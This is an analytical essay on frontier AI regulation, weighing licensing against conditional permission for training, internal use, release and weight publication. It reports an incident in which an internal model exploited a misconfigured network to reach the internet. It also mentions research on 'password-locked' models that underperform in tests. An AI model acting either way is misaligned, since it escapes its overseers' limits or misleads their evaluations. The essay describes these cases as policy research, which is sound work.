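Most of the frontier AI laws and bills put their heaviest duties on release, but a developer can cause harm before and after that point. It trains a model, usually lets its own staff use it, and may then offer it to the public as an online service or publish its weights so that anyone can run a copy. How well a regulator can enforce a rule on any of these acts depends on what officials can see and when, and on whether the developer can undo the act.

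| Act | What a regulator can observe | When | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | Chips, buildings and power use | Before the model is finished | Mostly: it can stop the run and delete the weights |
| Internal use | Little, unless the developer or an employee reports it | Often only after an incident | It can stop the use, but not everything the model has already done |
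| Public release as a service | The service itself | The same day | It can withdraw the service, but not the answers already given |
| Publishing the weights | The published files | The same day | No |

### What officials can see

Training is hard to hide because it needs so much hardware. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and even public satellite images show power lines large enough to supply it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts. The true number is probably higher, but each country's inspectors could still visit its share.

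An inspector who finds a data centre still has to work out what its chips are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a method for telling training from the everyday running of finished models. In a typical large training run, the chips compute in step and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm that software can detect. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, using a meter that takes two readings a second.

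An operator could disguise the rhythm by greatly varying the work in each step. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing to produce an equally good model. A real operator may find tricks that the simulations left out, and the method works only if somebody installs the meter.

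Cheaper training is a bigger threat to this visibility. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a plan for licensing frontier models modeled on American aircraft certification, cites a projection that capabilities costing over $150 million to train in 2024 would cost $1 million by 2028. A regulator that lowered its threshold to keep up would have far more projects to watch, and one that left it alone would miss dangerous models.

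Internal use is much harder to see than a release. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that a release produces user complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage, while internal use produces none of these. Internal use can also be riskier, because companies often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let these versions change code or start training runs. It doesn't always have a clear start date either, since a model can pass gradually from experiments into daily work.

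Current laws rely on what companies choose to report. California requires large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from internal use of their models, and New York's law imposes a nearly identical duty. Neither law requires developers to submit the underlying test data or defines the "extensive" internal use that triggers a risk review. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 would have banned only releases outside the developer's custody, so a company could have used a dangerous model in-house for years without breaking the ban.

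In September 2026, one of OpenAI's internal models exploited a misconfigured network to get limited internet access (Lorica 2026, *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*). OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. A company can cut off a model's access quickly, but it can't easily take back code the model has written across its systems, or what a successor learned with the model's help.

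Public release is the easiest act to police. Anyone with an account can see that a model is available, and Anthropic showed in June that a developer can switch one off within hours. A developer could still get a licence for one model and serve another, which Salvador calls model substitution. Researchers have also shown that a developer can "password-lock" a model so that it performs like a weaker one in tests unless the prompt contains a password.

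Publishing weights is just as visible, but nobody can reverse it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) calls the difficulty of stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading the "proliferation problem". The power to order a stop is almost useless after publication, and anyone with the files can strip out the safety training. A conditional permission would therefore have to rely on the developer getting its safeguards right the first time. This makes the case for an official check in advance strongest for publication, though the theft of unlicensed weights could have the same effect.

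### Release and internal use in the small model

The small model introduced earlier shows how much visibility matters. Suppose, with values chosen for illustration rather than estimated, that developers want to release 100 models and a regulator licenses 60 of them (e = 0.6). Safeguards leave 10% of the harm (r = 0.1), and under a permission developers would skip them for 10% of models (s = 0.1). Since everyone can see an unlicensed release, developers release only 5% of the 40 refused models anyway (b = 0.05).

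The licence regime results in less than half as much harm as the permission. Under the licence regime, the two defiant releases cause harm of 2 and the 60 licensed ones cause 6, for a total of 8, or 0.08 per model. Under the permission, the ten models without safeguards cause 10 and the other 90 cause 9, for a total of 19, or 0.19 per model.

Now suppose the same developers want to use the models internally, where a breach is hidden, and that they defy 60% of the refusals.

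| | Breach rate | Harm under the licence regime | Harm under the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Hidden internal use | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The ranking reverses because unlicensed use accounts for 0.24 of the harm instead of 0.02, while the result under permission doesn't depend on b. With these values, the licence regime leaves less harm only if developers defy fewer than about a third of refusals.

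The result for internal use depends on the generous assumption that developers who would secretly defy a refusal would still carry out safeguards that nobody can check. If they skipped those safeguards for more than about 22% of models, the licence regime would again leave less harm. By Becker's reasoning, they would skip safeguards less often than they would defy refusals, and a company can report a lawful use without confessing to an offence. But no regulator has measured either rate. If licence holders also skipped safeguards for one model in ten, the licence regime would leave harm of 0.13 for release and 0.35 for internal use.

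Nobody knows r for frontier models either. If safeguards removed only half the harm, the licence regime would still do better for public release, but it would leave harm of 0.32, four times as much as before. For internal use, the permission does better only if safeguards remove more than about 53% of the harm.

Both results are weaker still when the harm is a rare catastrophe. Suppose each model without safeguards has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, and safeguards cut this to 0.1%. With 100 models, the chance of at least one disaster from public release is about 8% under the licence regime and 17% under the permission regime. For hidden internal use, the chances are 26% and 17% respectively. Even the better design in each case leaves a risk that few governments would accept.

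### The literature on approval

The proposals for approving models in advance mostly date from 2023 and 2024, before any frontier AI law was in force. Anderljung and 23 colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wanted a process for setting safety standards and a way to enforce them. They also wanted registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing. They treated licensing as one option for enforcement, alongside a supervisor with the power to penalise firms.

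The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell asked in "An FDA for AI?" (2024) whether the agency's methods would work for AI. According to Salvador, they found a poor match, because drug approval relies on large samples and well-defined risks. Researchers can count heart attacks among thousands of trial patients, but they have no comparable count of how often a model helps somebody build a weapon. Carpenter and Ezell also explained that firms tend to behave well before such an agency because a drug company earns most from its newest products, and cheating on one application would endanger the next. Salvador thinks this applies even more to AI developers, because newer models overtake theirs within a year.

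Salvador's own plan would work as follows.

1. Before training a model above a compute threshold, the developer applies for authorisation and describes the model's expected capabilities and its security measures.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment for each.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments. The regulator, with full access to the model, repeats a sample of them.
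4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document stating where the developer may deploy it. Any other deployment is illegal.
5. Inspections, incident reports and repeated tests continue for as long as the model is in use.

Salvador rates secret training a "shallow" problem, one that regulators can readily solve, and covert internal use a "deep" one. This fits the example above, where licensing fails only when the breach is hidden. Aircraft certification has also failed, as when Boeing concealed what it knew about unsafe systems while the authorities were certifying its 737 MAX. Salvador suggests that aircraft makers need new approvals less often than drug companies, and so have less to lose by cheating.

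Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) were more sceptical in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, which examines whether governments could carry out disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Stanford HAI's short version of the article, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria, which could take years to establish.

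Newer proposals tend to build towards approval in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government of planned training runs, submit risk assessments as models become more dangerous, and perhaps eventually seek approval for particular runs. Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) argues for registering frontier models and autonomous agents, and for regulatory markets. Some of this is becoming law. New York's act requires large developers to file a statement with the state before developing or operating a frontier model there, and to renew it every two years.

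### Objections to licensing

Safety tests may be too unreliable to support a licence. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) argues that if developers with full access to their models can't predict or eliminate failures, a government can't certify a model as safe, and its certificate would offer "at most a false sense of security". American rules for rocket launches cap expected casualties at 0.0001, but nobody can calculate such a figure for a language model. Weak tests are also a problem for conditional permission, since its safeguards include the same tests. Licences carry the additional risk that customers may trust an official stamp more than they would trust the company's own report.

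Regulators may also lack the expertise to judge the tests. Salvador reports that about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, compared with 15% of all American workers, while the FAA employs over 1,400 specialists to certify aircraft. An AI regulator would need fewer specialists, since only a handful of models would be under review at a time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that officials are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. It recommends starting with broad principles and close supervision, and adding precise rules as the regulator learns. This advice suits a permission with an active supervisor better than a licence with fixed pass marks.

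Private testers could fill the gap, but Lorica points to the credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to bad mortgage securities while taking fees from the banks that issued them. Lorica would prefer a body like Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation with independent standards. Anthropic has given researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's.

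Opponents also say that licensing protects incumbents, a charge David Sacks made against Amodei's plan. AEI says economists were not surprised when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. An agency can favour established firms without corruption, because regulators tend to approve familiar applicants faster and on less evidence. Salvador considers the problem easy to solve with subsidies, since only very large projects would need a licence, but that depends on the threshold staying high. But a regulator can watch five laboratories much more closely than fifty, and *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that decentralising AI may make enforcement harder.

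Whether developers could avoid regulation by moving abroad depends on which activity is regulated. A company can avoid a national training licence by training elsewhere, but selling to a country's public brings it within reach of that country's release rules. Once weights are published in any country, people everywhere can download them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British policy, warns that overly strict rules in the UK might deny people there the benefits of AI without reducing global risks much. This objection is weaker for the United States, which has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers, though a slow American licensing process would delay American models but not Chinese ones.

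### Free speech and publication

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish also raises a constitutional question. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) draws on a dispute over the encryption controls of the 1990s, in which the government required Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing his encryption program, Snuffle. A federal district court held that his source code was speech. An appeals court agreed but doubted that object code, which instructs a machine, deserved the same protection. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not weights, which no human reads as an expression of ideas. It probably also protects text that people produce with a model.

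If a court did find protected speech, it would treat a licensing scheme as an administrative prior restraint, meaning that officials must approve speech in advance. Such a scheme can survive if it sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, allows judicial review and makes the government justify a refusal. A court might waive these conditions for a rule that applies regardless of content. If the court saw the safety tests as regulating content, the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think that is possible for models that help build biological weapons, because in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld limits on teaching terrorist groups without requiring proof of an imminent attack. They favour restricting dangerous models, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,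 so they may be optimistic about how courts would rule.

The June order against Anthropic looks weak under the same conditions because it came with no published standard, no deadline and little prospect of judicial review. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would have a better chance of being enforced.

### Mixed designs

Legislators can fix particular weaknesses in either design while keeping its default. As in the earlier version of the model, the most valuable fix is to attach safeguards to every licence and exception. Without safeguards, public release in the example above would leave 0.62 of the harm instead of 0.08.

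Published release standards would let a developer find out before launch what evidence it needs, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could do in June. A court could also check whether the developer had met them. But a standard written too early may test for the wrong dangers, so it makes sense to start with principles and move to rules, as Schuett and colleagues suggest.

A deadline for official decisions keeps a slow agency from blocking everyone, but it can also let dangerous products through. The 1938 US drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to block an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mainly abroad. A statute could instead let an applicant sue a late agency, so that a missed deadline would not approve the model or leave the application undecided indefinitely.

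Expiring licences deal with the problem of tests going out of date. A model can become more capable after approval, even if its weights do not change, because developers build better tools around it. When a licence expires, the developer has to show that the model is still safe, whereas under an open-ended licence the regulator has to notice the change. Expiry does not help with weights that are already public. Salvador thinks regular renewal is unnecessary because newer models soon replace old ones, and would instead repeat the tests while a model is in use.

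Mandatory reporting addresses internal use only if somebody can check the reports. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring the underlying test data as well as summaries, and basing duties on what a model does inside the company, such as work the company relies on. They also consider a fixed limit on the total computing a model may use before it must undergo an assessment, which would be easier to verify but might be a poor measure of risk. Another option they raise is to block a company's public releases until it shows that its internal use complies. Anyone could see whether the company had obeyed the block, even though its internal use is hidden, and a developer that depends on new products could hardly ignore the penalty.

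The regulator would still need a tip. Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions came to light in 2015 when an employee defied supervisors and told regulators. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded more than $500 million to whistleblowers in 2021 alone. California protects some AI employees who report dangers, but New York's law has no equivalent, according to Kwon and Casper, and neither state's law offers rewards comparable to the commission's.

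An emergency stop power covers cases where an approval was wrong or a safeguard failed. It works best against a publicly available service, but for internal use it depends on prior reporting. Whoever uses the power should have to give reasons and hold a hearing within days, a duty that was missing in June.

The Institute for Law and AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, written during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, proposes a ban that applies to the government itself and combines several of these repairs. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, prosecutions and military deployments at home, and agencies could not use AI for them unless Congress passed a law approving the particular system. The statute would exempt testing, and perhaps narrow systems that are unlikely to replace many officials. An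 approval could set out who may use the system and which changes are allowed, require reports, expire on a fixed date, and become void if the agency breached any safeguard.

The argument for a ban here is that software built to obey would carry out unlawful orders that soldiers and civil servants can refuse. The ban would stay in place until a legislature acted, as with live face recognition under the EU AI Act. The proposal concedes that a gridlocked Congress might block useful systems and recommends a new expert office to help members judge them.

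Because much of this work is secret, the ban would be hard to enforce, as would a ban on a company's internal use. LawAI therefore proposes civil and criminal penalties for officials who wilfully break the ban and vendors who wilfully help them. A developer asked to supply an unapproved system would then have its own reason to refuse. But federal prosecutors answer to the president, so the threat might have little effect until the administration changed.
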